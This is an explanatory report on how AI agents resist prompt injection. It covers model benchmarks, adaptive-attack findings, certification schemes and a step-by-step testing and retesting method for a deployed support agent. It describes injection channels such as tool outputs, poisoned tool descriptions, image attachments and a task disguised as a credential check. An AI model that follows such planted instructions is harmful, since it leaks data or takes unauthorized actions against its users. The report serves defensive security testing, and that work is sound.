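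Each model responds five times to all 21 attacks in each of the 30 versions, which gives 3,150 replies. Each reply is scored from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (the attack fully achieved its goal), and the average is the model's vulnerability score.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score of the 34 models overall and in each of the three versions, so the choice of defence made little difference to which model was safest. The type of attack mattered more, as the best and worst models varied with, for example, whether the attacker wanted a particular answer or a tool call, and whether the attack was direct or indirect. Bazinska and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a model for their own use. They also found that letting models reason before answering usually made them more secure, while larger models without reasoning were no more secure than smaller ones.

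The score measures only the middle factor in the formula, how often the model obeys hostile text it has read. It doesn't measure utility, how likely the agent is to open the poisoned document, whether the harness would block the resulting call, or whether the attack would survive the steps that follow.

Even the middle factor isn't a property of the model alone, because each saved prompt includes its own instructions and, when needed, tool definitions. A different list of tools might change the reply. Companies also often run their closed models with filters that testers can't remove, whereas Bazinska and colleagues tested open-weight models directly.

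The newer models had a further advantage because the players wrote their attacks against older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never had a chance to adapt them to Haiku 4.5. In the later competition, where people attacked it directly, Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.3% and did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### What AI companies report about their own models

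Companies publish test results for new models in system cards, and Anthropic's are the most detailed on prompt injection. Anthropic has reported results on a benchmark of tool-use attacks from the security company Gray Swan separately from results against adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks to suit the model. According to Dziemian and colleagues, adaptive tests have used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan developed.

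The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much one model can vary. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it never succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% had worked by the 200th. With added safeguards, the latter figure was still 57.1%. (These two percentages are what 11 and 8 successes in 14 test cases would give, so the benefit of the safeguards may rest on only three cases.)

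The safeguards made a much larger difference when the model used a web browser. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, compares three models:

| Model | Computer use, single attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

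The browser percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 148 cases, while the computer-use figures are rates per attempt. The two may not be on the same scale, so the table doesn't show how much riskier a browser is.

In the browser test, safeguards cut the number of successful attacks on Opus 4.6 from 119 to 11 without any change to the model, so the first number greatly overstates the protected product's vulnerability. Replacing the model helped even more than adding safeguards. Attackers succeeded only once against Mythos Preview without safeguards. This is some of the strongest evidence that a developer can build resistance into a model, though it comes from the company that sells both models.

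Later models have not improved on every test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but the model scored between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview in coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the card for presenting several declines in safety under a reassuring headline, including a decline in how well the model and its safeguards block injections.

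Scores from different cards are hard to compare because the attacks may have changed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives success rates of 0.41% against the new model and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 for adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in its own coding test. It's at least as likely that the later attacks were stronger as that Opus 4.6 is safer than both of its successors.

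OpenAI and Google have published less detail. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks but did not separate them by environment or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over earlier models without giving the success rates. Customers therefore cannot use those cards to compare GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 with Opus 4.6. Both companies have since released newer models.

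A model's name can also refer to a system that includes safeguards outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In the framework study, a filter on the provider's side stopped dozens of the runs with the earlier Fable 5 before the model produced any output. Shaikh and Montaruli excluded those runs when they calculated Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.4%. Counting them all as successful attacks would have raised the rate to 13.5%.

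### Why a low score can mislead

A low attack success rate may mean only that the attacks were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed set of attacks or against automated attacks not designed for that defence. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

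In one type of automated attack, as in AutoDojo, a language model keeps rewriting the hostile text based on earlier results. In another, the researchers train the attacking model itself on the results. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

The defences included spotlighting and repeating the user's request, both of which Sakib and colleagues also tested. Attack success rates were as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% for both defences when the attacks were adaptive. In one successful injection, the attacker disguised the malicious task as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the task appeared to be a step towards fulfilling it.

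Training a model to resist injection doesn't solve the problem either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, only 1.9% of attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded on AgentDojo, but it is one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues conclude are not robust. It was also tested in the public competition, where the open-weight models, including SecAlign, were generally less resistant than the Claude and GPT models.

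For the same reason, the 1.5% for Opus 4.8 in the framework study is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, since all the models faced the same 45 attacks. The competition and the adaptive tests in system cards are more informative. Models still differed widely in both, so the more resistant models' advantage is not just familiarity with old attacks.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. That effort still matters to a real attacker, and a resistant model increases it. In the computer-use tests, about one attempt in six worked on Opus 4.6, compared with one in 230 on Mythos Preview. But attackers can often make those attempts on their own copy of a product, where the eventual victim won't notice the failures. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models,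 those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A success rate of 0.5% therefore reflects how hard it was to find a working attack on Opus 4.5, not how likely that attack is to work again.

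## What can a certificate for a model alone promise?

A company that wants to use an AI agent may ask for a certificate that the underlying model resists prompt injection. The value of such a certificate depends on what exactly it claims. Suppose a developer tests a model and 0.5% of the attacks succeed. The developer could turn that result into any of three claims:

1. In one named configuration, 0.5% of attacks succeeded.
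2. In every configuration of a defined class, at most 0.5% of attacks succeed.
3. The model is resistant to prompt injection.

### The evidence each claim needs

To support a claim about one configuration, the developer has to test that configuration and name its parts, including the model version, the harness and the tools. To be 95% confident that the true attack success rate is below 0.5%, the developer needs about 600 independent attempts with no successes, because at a rate of 0.5%, that many attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. The claim also has to name the attacks. CAISI raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81% in the same simulated workplace by writing better attacks.

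A claim about a class is much harder to support because it covers configurations that nobody has tested:

for every configuration c in the class, ASR(model, c) ≤ 0.5%

Even with a single harness, an agent with 20 optional tools has 2²⁰ possible inventories, or just over a million. If a tester tries 59 at random and all of them pass, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all the inventories would pass. But up to 52,000 could still fail, and a customer might be using one of them.

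The small experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that removing tools sometimes makes an attack easier, so testing only the largest tool inventory may miss vulnerabilities that appear with smaller ones.

The class of agents also has to be narrow. In the tests by Sakib and colleagues, the same hostile text never worked on GPT-5.4 when placed in a tool's output but worked 29.4% of the time when placed in a tool's description. A claim of "at most 0.5%" is therefore false for GPT-5.4 if the class includes agents with tools written by strangers. It might be true for agents whose owners write all the tools, but a test with one kind of hostile text can't establish that.

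The strongly supported claims about a class of configurations are about permissions. If no configuration in the class lets the agent send data out, the rate of data theft is zero throughout the class. Alhindi's scripted attacker gave a similar but less certain limit of 27% for agents with only the functions their tasks needed. Limits like these hold for both weak and strong models, so they belong on a certificate for the agent rather than the model.

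An unqualified claim that a model is resistant to prompt injection has no support. One successful attack in any configuration refutes it, and in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers succeeded against all 13 models. The claim would be unsupported even for a model that nobody had yet beaten, because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

### How a small rate adds up

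Even a true rate of 0.5% can mean a high risk over time. If each hostile item that an agent reads succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n items is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance passes 50% at 139 items. To keep it below 1% over 200 items, the rate for each item would have to be about 0.005%, a hundredth of the original figure. Confirming a rate that low would take about 60,000 independent attempts without a success.

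The number of hostile items depends on where the agent works. In these invented examples, all four agents use the same model with the same 0.5% rate:

| Agent | Outside items read per year | Hostile share | Hostile items | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only on its owner's files | 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| Reads one person's email | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 5% |
| Answers customers' messages | 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 200 | 63% |
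| Researches topics on the web | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

A developer testing a model doesn't know any of the numbers in the middle columns. The last column gives each user of the email assistant a 5% chance of a successful attack in a year, but a vendor with 1,000 users should expect about 50 successful attacks in that time.

Real attempts are rarely independent. They may share the same wording, or reach an agent whose setup makes every attack easier or harder. An average rate of 0.5% can therefore describe very different situations. In each of these, 200 hostile items produce one success on average:

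| What lies behind the 0.5% | Chance of at least one success in 200 items | Average number of successes, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent obeys 0.5% of the time | 63% | 1.6 |
| One agent in 10 obeys 5% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 10 |
| One agent in 200 always obeys, the rest never | 0.5% | 200 |

So correlation makes a given customer less likely to suffer any successful attacks, but the unlucky customers suffer many. A customer can't tell from the average which group its own agent is in, but might find out by testing that agent.

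Anthropic's computer-use results for Claude Opus 4.6 show clear signs that attack attempts were correlated. The success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 95% by the sixteenth. Some test cases were evidently much harder to attack than others.

The calculation also changes if an attacker learns from failures and finds an email that works half the time. The reruns after the competition make this plausible. Sending that email twice gives a 75% chance of at least one success, whatever the average in the developer's test. The independent formula is therefore a reasonable guide to scattered attacks by strangers who know nothing about the agent, but it can badly understate the risk from one persistent attacker.

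### What existing schemes cover

Governments have used Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, since the 1990s. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for AI models and AI systems. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI, is writing voluntary guidance. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers a private certificate for agents, AIUC-1.

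| Scheme | What it covers | Who answers for later changes | Is the tool inventory in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in a stated configuration | The vendor, who applies to have a new version covered | Only the tools that the vendor includes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model | The model's developer | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A whole system with a stated purpose | The system's provider, or whoever substantially modifies it | Yes, as part of the system |
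| NIST overlays | Nothing, since they are guidance and not a certificate | The organisation that uses them | Planned, but the volume on agents comes last |
| AIUC-1 | One identified agent | The certified company, with regular outside tests | Yes, but the company chooses which tools |

Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes a document that defines the "target of evaluation". It names the exact version of the product, the parts the evaluation covers, the threats, and the assumptions about the surroundings, such as that administrators are trustworthy. A laboratory then evaluates the product against that document. The certificate applies only to that version in its evaluated configuration, which a manual tells customers how to set up. A customer who turns on an extra feature may still be safe, but the certificate no longer covers that customer's setup. If the vendor later changes the product,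 the certifying body can extend the certificate for a minor change but requires a new evaluation for a major one.

Applied to an agent, this approach would produce a claim about one named configuration, including a list of its tools. The weakness is that a vendor can choose a configuration that few customers want. In 1995, under an older American scheme, Windows NT 3.5 earned a government security rating as a stand-alone computer with no network connection. A certificate for an email assistant without its sending tool would similarly cover a version that few customers want.

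### Models and systems in EU law

The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. These requirements don't produce a certificate that a model is safe in a customer's product.

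For systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, the Act requires an assessment of the whole system. The system has to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, a description that fits prompt injection. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a company that makes one can take on the duties of the original provider. But a modification is substantial only if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider that plans for extra tools from the start could therefore add them later without a new assessment. Many agents, including most email assistants, are not in a high-risk category.

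The Act's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models does require developers who sign it to test their most capable models with software and tools like those the models will have in use. But the Code focuses on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. A test of whether a model with tools can help design a weapon is weak evidence about whether a company's email assistant will follow a stranger's instructions.

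### NIST's work on agents

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which CAISI issued in January, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. CAISI asks how security risks vary with the model, the surrounding software, the tools and the method of deployment. It also asks how to assess a particular agent, given that not every threat applies to every agent, and what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models. A certificate should address these questions, but NIST has not yet answered them in a finished standard.

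The closest thing to an answer will be a set of "overlays", which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and teams of agents. (The title says "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 required federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) An outline in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts the volume on agents last in the series, which NIST plans to finish in 2027. NIST says organisations will be free to use as much or as little of the overlays as they like, so following them will not amount to certification.

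Other parts of the work have moved faster. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in November, classifies attacks and defences. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents, and is taking comments until December 18. A shared vocabulary would help certifiers name the attacks they tested, but it doesn't set a pass mark. NIST has also begun a series, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions.

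### A certificate made for agents

AIUC issues a certificate for an agent after outside auditors accredited under AIUC-1 check the agent's safeguards and AIUC runs repeated technical tests. AIUC describes this process in its July 2026 response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

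The standard covers the agent's tools. It requires safeguards against unauthorized tool calls, and outside experts must test tool calls at least every three months. The agent's access to data should depend on its task and its user's role. The company must also document which system changes need formal approval and put someone in charge of each.

AIUC-1 leaves a gap when tools change without the company's involvement. It divides its controls into things a company should do and things it may do, and it puts checking whether an MCP server has altered a tool's definition after approval in the second group. A company could therefore do everything it should and still miss the rewritten tool description in Microsoft's finance scenario.

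AIUC argues that an assessment of the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". AIUC sells assessments of deployments, an interest it discloses, but the experiments on permissions and on the location of hostile text support its argument.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser is more cautious about the certificate. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and has similar freedom over the tools, data flows and setting. Common Criteria has the same weakness, but there a public document fixes the target. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

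Zeltser also worries about incentives. The vendor picks and pays its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which rated their customers too generously before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. That gives them a reason to be strict, but only if insured losses would exceed the income from certificates.

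### Who is responsible for what?

The companies that develop models don't claim sole responsibility for the safety of agents. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) comes from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. It divides the work roughly as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how customers will use the model, assess its general risks, and keep improving its defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory |
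| Deployers | Isolate the agent, give it the least privilege it needs, check its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour, and keep logs where appropriate |
| Users | Decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke |

The brief's reason for this division is that the harm an injection can do depends heavily on the agent's permissions, which Alhindi's experiment supports. The brief recommends limits outside the model's control, such as restrictions on tools, so that no text can make the agent bypass them.

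Usually only deployers know which tools and credentials an agent has, so any fair division of this work would leave much of it to them, even though model developers might seem to be pushing it onto their customers.

The brief is vaguer about companies that supply tools and harnesses. It defines them and lists them among the responsible parties, but gives them no duties. This matters when the maker of an MCP server changes a tool's description, because the model is still the one its developer tested, and the deployer may not know that anything has changed. As a partial solution, the brief mentions that some developers offer directories of vetted tools and that customers can test any other tool in isolation before giving it real data.

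*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) explains that responsibility is easy to misplace because a failure may appear at a different stage from the one that made it possible. If an agent deletes a file after reading a hostile page, the failure appears while the agent is running and looks like bad judgment by the model. But it may have originated when someone gave the agent an unnecessary permission to delete files. The paper's framework is a way of sorting published work, not an experiment, but an investigator could use the distinction to decide whether the developer or the deployer should fix the problem.

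Official bodies haven't settled the matter either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), written after a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the topics for future work. Bank regulators have a simpler task because they already supervise the deployer. The OCC (2026), which oversees national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, with separate parts on outside vendors and on testing.

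### The case for certifying models

Certificates for models are useful because buyers can compare models only if someone has tested them in the same way. The differences are large. In the framework study by Shaikh and Montaruli, attack success rates ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%. Even a certificate that only steered buyers away from the weakest models would prevent many successful attacks.

Testing a model once also costs much less than testing every agent that uses it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thorough test costs $50,000 and 10,000 companies build agents on the same model. Separate tests would cost $500 million in total, while one shared test would cost $50,000, or $5 per company. Most of those companies would never pay for their own test, and a small business with an email assistant probably has nobody who could write a good attack. The model's developer has experts who can,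 and it can train the model to fix the weaknesses they find.

These are good reasons to test models and publish the results, but they don't justify claiming more than the tests showed. Model rankings can change with the harness or the location of the hostile text, so a single ranking can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. A certificate based on a fixed test would also give developers a reason to train for that test, as some may already have done for AgentDojo's standard attack.

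Companies that can't run attacks can still do much of what they need to do. Anyone who manages an email assistant can check whether it can write to strangers and turn that off if it isn't needed. A small company can also buy a product that the vendor has tested with a fixed set of tools. But the vendor's result covers only those tools, so it no longer applies once the customer connects another.

Another danger is that thousands of companies may choose the same model because of its certificate, and one new attack may then work on all of them. AIUC similarly warns that a few certification firms or methods could become a source of "correlated false confidence".

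### Using a model's result in a deployment assessment

AIUC proposes two layers for banks. Model developers would publish consistent information and tell customers about changes, and banks could share the cost of checking it. Each bank would then assess its own agent and remain responsible for the outcome. The same arrangement could work outside banking, if the developer's results are detailed enough to be useful:

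1. The developer tests the model in several reference configurations and publishes a separate rate for each injection surface and type of harm, along with the attacks and the share of ordinary tasks completed.
2. The deployer lists the agent's tools and permissions, and works out where outsiders can place text and what harm the agent could do.
3. The deployer picks the published rates that match those surfaces and harms. If several match, it uses the worst one instead of an average.
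4. It estimates how many hostile items the agent will read and what a success would cost.
5. If the risk is too high, or no reference configuration is close enough, it removes a permission, adds an approval step or tests its own agent.

The agent that answers customers' messages reads 200 hostile ones a year. The developer reports that 0.5% of attacks succeed through tool outputs and 5% through tool descriptions. The company wrote all the agent's tools itself, so the 0.5% rate applies, and the company should expect about one successful attack a year.

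The agent can give refunds of up to $50 without approval. The company can easily accept one wrongful refund a year. But an attacker who finds a message that works will send it again. If it works half the time, sending it 100 times in a day would bring in $2,500, so the company also limits automatic refunds to a total of $500 a day. AIUC also uses refunds as an example, and its list of evidence includes the transaction limits, records of tool calls and the results of an outside test that attempts unauthorized actions.

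The same agent can also export the whole customer database. Even one successful attack a year is far too many here, so limiting the number of exports wouldn't help. The company therefore replaces the export tool with one that looks up only the customer in the current conversation. The model's rate is 0.5% in both cases, but the company can accept it only for refunds, where the harness caps the loss.

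The written assessment should state the configuration it covers, the remaining risks, who accepted them, and which changes would require a new test. It should also list which of the developer's results it relied on, because a new version of the model can make them out of date even if the company changes nothing.

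## How should a deployed agent be tested, and when should it be retested?

If no developer has tested a model in a setup like a company's own, the company has to test its agent itself. It can do so in six steps. Some are ordinary security practice, and others follow from the experiments on agents:

| Step | What it shows that the other steps miss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record the configuration | Which agent the results apply to | Established for software, only proposed for agents |
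| Label the tools and find the paths between them | Harm that takes several tools, each harmless alone | Tracing data flows is established. The three labels come from the lethal trifecta and Meta's rule |
| Remove needless tools and permissions | Which risks the company can eliminate outright | Established, as least privilege |
| Run a script that obeys every injection | The most harm the permissions allow, whatever the model | Inferred, mainly from Alhindi's experiment |
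| Attack the real model and measure utility | How often the agent fails, and whether it still does its job | Attacking one's own system is established. Testing every surface separately is inferred from the ranking inversions |
| Retest after changes | Whether the old results still apply | Established for software. The rules for partial retests are inferred |

Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent with the same refund limits as in the earlier example ($50 per refund and $500 a day). The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their records and sends replies. It can also open web pages, and it can track parcels through the courier's MCP server.

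### Recording the configuration

The shop records the model and harness versions, the standing instructions, and every tool with its full description and input schema. It also records each credential's permissions, the data sources, and the actions that need approval.

Software companies keep similar lists of a product's components, called bills of materials. An ordinary one wouldn't show whether an agent can email strangers without approval, so Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a version with fields for permissions, memory and approval rules. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would also include the prompts and starting memory, which affect an agent's behaviour but aren't part of any software package.

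Dutta and Moharir's software can compare two versions of an agent's record, and it correctly identified all 33 changes they made to the records of 13 open-source agents. But they made those changes in the records, so the test doesn't show that a company would notice an unrecorded change to the agent. It is safer to generate the record from the running agent, for instance by saving the tool definitions that the harness puts in the prompt.

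Testing a deployed agent takes more than checking its settings file. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, collected 104 public configuration files for the OpenClaw agent from GitHub in April 2026. Of the 82 they could parse, 51 required authentication to reach the agent, but only 3 limited the commands it could run and none turned on its sandbox. Authentication stops strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but not from sending text it will read. Most of the files were templates or backups, so agents in use may have better settings.

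The effect of a missing setting can also depend on the harness version. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), OpenClaw versions since about the start of April 2026 use a sandbox by default if one is available. The same configuration file could therefore leave an agent without a sandbox in an older version but not in a newer one.

### Finding the paths

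The shop then labels its tools:

| Tool | Untrusted-input | Private-data | Outward-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the support inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up any customer's record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send email to any address | No | No | Yes |
| Give a refund | No | No | Yes |
| Open any web page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track a parcel | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these labels are easy to miss. Customer records contain untrusted text because customers write parts of them, such as delivery instructions. The parcel tool is an outward-action tool because whatever the agent enters goes to the courier's server.

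Four tools can bring in hostile text, two can read private data, and three can send that data out (email, the web reader and the parcel tool). That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible paths for data theft. There are also four paths to a wrongful refund, one for each tool that can bring in hostile text.

A person can trace these by hand for six tools. For larger agents, *AgentFlow* (2026) describes software that analyzes an agent's source code to work out which tools the agent can call and what those tools can reach.

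Labels on an agent's tools show only where private data could leak. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) wrote a bill of materials for MCP tools that marks where private data can come from and where it can go. Checks based on it found all 12 design mistakes of the kinds they covered, such as a recipient field that accepts any address, but also raised 9 false alarms. Hao and Tan needed logs of real runs to confirm that private data had reached an outgoing message.

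Security scanners for MCP servers have a similar weakness. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study in which human reviewers confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts.

### Removing tools and running the script

The support agent hardly needs the web, so the shop removes the web reader. It also limits the inbox and record tools to the customer in the current conversation, and the email tool to the address in that customer's record. The harness fills in the tracking number, so the agent can't send the courier anything else. Hostile text may still make the agent reveal a customer's data, but only to that customer.

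Next, the tester replaces the model with a script like Alhindi's and plants instructions in five places: the text of emails, their attachments, the parts of the record that customers write, the parcel tool's output and the parcel tool's description. From each place, the script tries to steal data, write to a stranger and get a refund.

If the restrictions work, the script can get only refunds, up to $500 a day. If it can open another customer's record, a label or a permission check is wrong. A test with a resistant model might never reveal that mistake, because the model might never attempt the call. But the script can't measure harm that needs no tool call, such as a false answer to a customer.

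The shop should also test its fixes. Hao and Tan added input checks, lists of approved recipients and better logs to three sets of tools. Their code analysis then found no remaining problems. Attacks succeeded less often against the fixed email and cryptocurrency tools, but their success rate against the document tools rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. That comparison had only 36 runs, so the rise may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat a clean code analysis as proof that a fix worked.

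### Attacking the real model

Customers are supposed to make requests, so the tester can't count every instruction the agent follows as a successful attack. An attack succeeds if the agent does something the shop's rules forbid, such as refunding an order that arrived on time and undamaged. The tester should judge this from the log of tool calls, not from what the agent says it did.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations, averaging about 15 turns. The benchmark covers safety more broadly than injection, including two kinds of pressure that a support agent faces. In some cases hostile text arrives through a tool, and in others the user keeps pressing for a forbidden action or relies on an expired approval.

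They found that attackers did better when they could read the agent's replies and adjust. The share of attacks that led to a forbidden action rose from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also failed more often in longer conversations, with a failure rate of 5% when the conversation stopped after one turn and 22% when it ran its full course. The shop's tester should therefore exchange several emails with the agent in each test instead of sending single emails.

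Each of the five places needs its own test attacks, because a model can resist hostile text in one place and follow it in another. Attachments are easy to overlook, but in Hao and Tan's tests of four older OpenAI models, attacks hidden in images succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for poisoned tool descriptions. A customer's screenshot of a damaged parcel could contain such an attack.

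To measure utility, the shop needs harmless requests that resemble the attacks. Asif and colleagues paired attacks with "safe twins", which keep the task and tools but change the detail that makes the action forbidden. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 74% of the safe twins. Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% of them, but it also carried out a forbidden action in 7% of the attacks. The shop could pair an angry demand for an undeserved refund with an equally angry demand from a customer whose parcel arrived broken.

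### How many trials are enough?

If n independent attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. This is why supporting a limit of 0.5% takes 600 attacks with no successes. With 300 failed attacks, the limit is about 1%. A single success among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

If the tester divides the 300 attacks equally among the five places, each place gets 60, which supports a limit of only 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% for every place takes 300 attacks per place, or 1,500 in total.

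The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 MCP servers for openly hostile tool descriptions and found none. The 3/n rule would put the true share below about 0.02%, but the search could have missed disguised instructions. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, used different checks and flagged possible tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers, but treats such counts as estimates.

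Repeating an attack is not the same as trying a new one. Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times and counted the combinations that failed at least once:

| Model | One run | Three runs | Five runs | Ten runs | Ten runs, if every run had the same chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 40% |
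| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 42% | 51% | 93% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, running each combination once would have missed about 8 of every 11 that failed within ten runs. The 11% is also well below the 26% in the last column, so failures cluster in certain combinations. Repeating attacks therefore helps find weak spots but adds less evidence than trying new ones. Thirty attacks run ten times each are not 300 independent trials, so if no attack succeeds in any run, the 3/n rule applies with n = 30 and gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of attacks that would work within ten tries.

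When a test uses an adaptive attacker, the attempts aren't independent, because each one builds on the last. For these tests, the shop should report how many people or programs attacked the agent, how many attempts they had and whether any attempt succeeded.

### Which changes call for a retest?

A full retest after every change would be expensive, and some results stay valid when only part of the agent changes. These minimum retests follow from the experiments, but nobody has tested them as a policy:

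| Change | Minimum retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Labels, paths and script. New attacks that use the tool, and saved attacks everywhere else | Its description enters every prompt and may change how the model responds to old attacks |
| Edited description | Saved attacks and ordinary tasks. New attacks through the description if an outsider wrote it | The permissions are the same, but the model reads something new |
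| Wider credentials | Paths and script. New attacks aimed at the harm that has become possible | The model may read the same text as before, but attackers have new goals |
| New data source | Labels, paths and script. New attacks through that source | Hostile text has another way in, and there may be more data to steal |
| Model update | All tests of the real model, with new adaptive attacks | The script's results still hold, because no permission has changed |
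| Harness update | Everything | Both the prompt and the permission checks may have changed |

Removing a tool is also a reason to run the saved attacks, because a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that some attacks work better when an agent has fewer tools.

Rerunning saved tests is established practice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document collection changes. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set each time and measures the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome. Suppose the support agent can answer, refund or ask a human. If the new version makes a different choice on 6 of 200 saved requests, the share is 3%, and someone should look at those 6. This measure would miss a refund that rose from $5 to $50,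 because both outcomes are refunds.

The shop may not know its model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a hosted model without changing the address that customers use, and that they rarely disclose what got worse. The shop should therefore also run its saved tests on a schedule.

### How often do tools change?

Between July 21 and 24, 2026, 193 of the 464 internet-facing MCP servers that Padilla had confirmed (41.6%) disappeared from the next scan. Many were probably short-lived test deployments, and losing a server is different from having one of its tools change. But any agent that depended on one of these servers would have lost some of its tools within three days.

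Entries in the official MCP registry change more slowly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 servers over 89 days. Within 30 days, about 11.9% changed something in their entry and 3.3% changed their description, which is a short summary of the server, not the tool descriptions that a model reads. Even at this pace, if changes were independent, an agent with ten such servers would have a 72% chance of at least one entry changing within 30 days.

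Kraishan found that the registry keeps no history of tool definitions, though it does record where servers run. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a hostile takeover would look the same in the registry.

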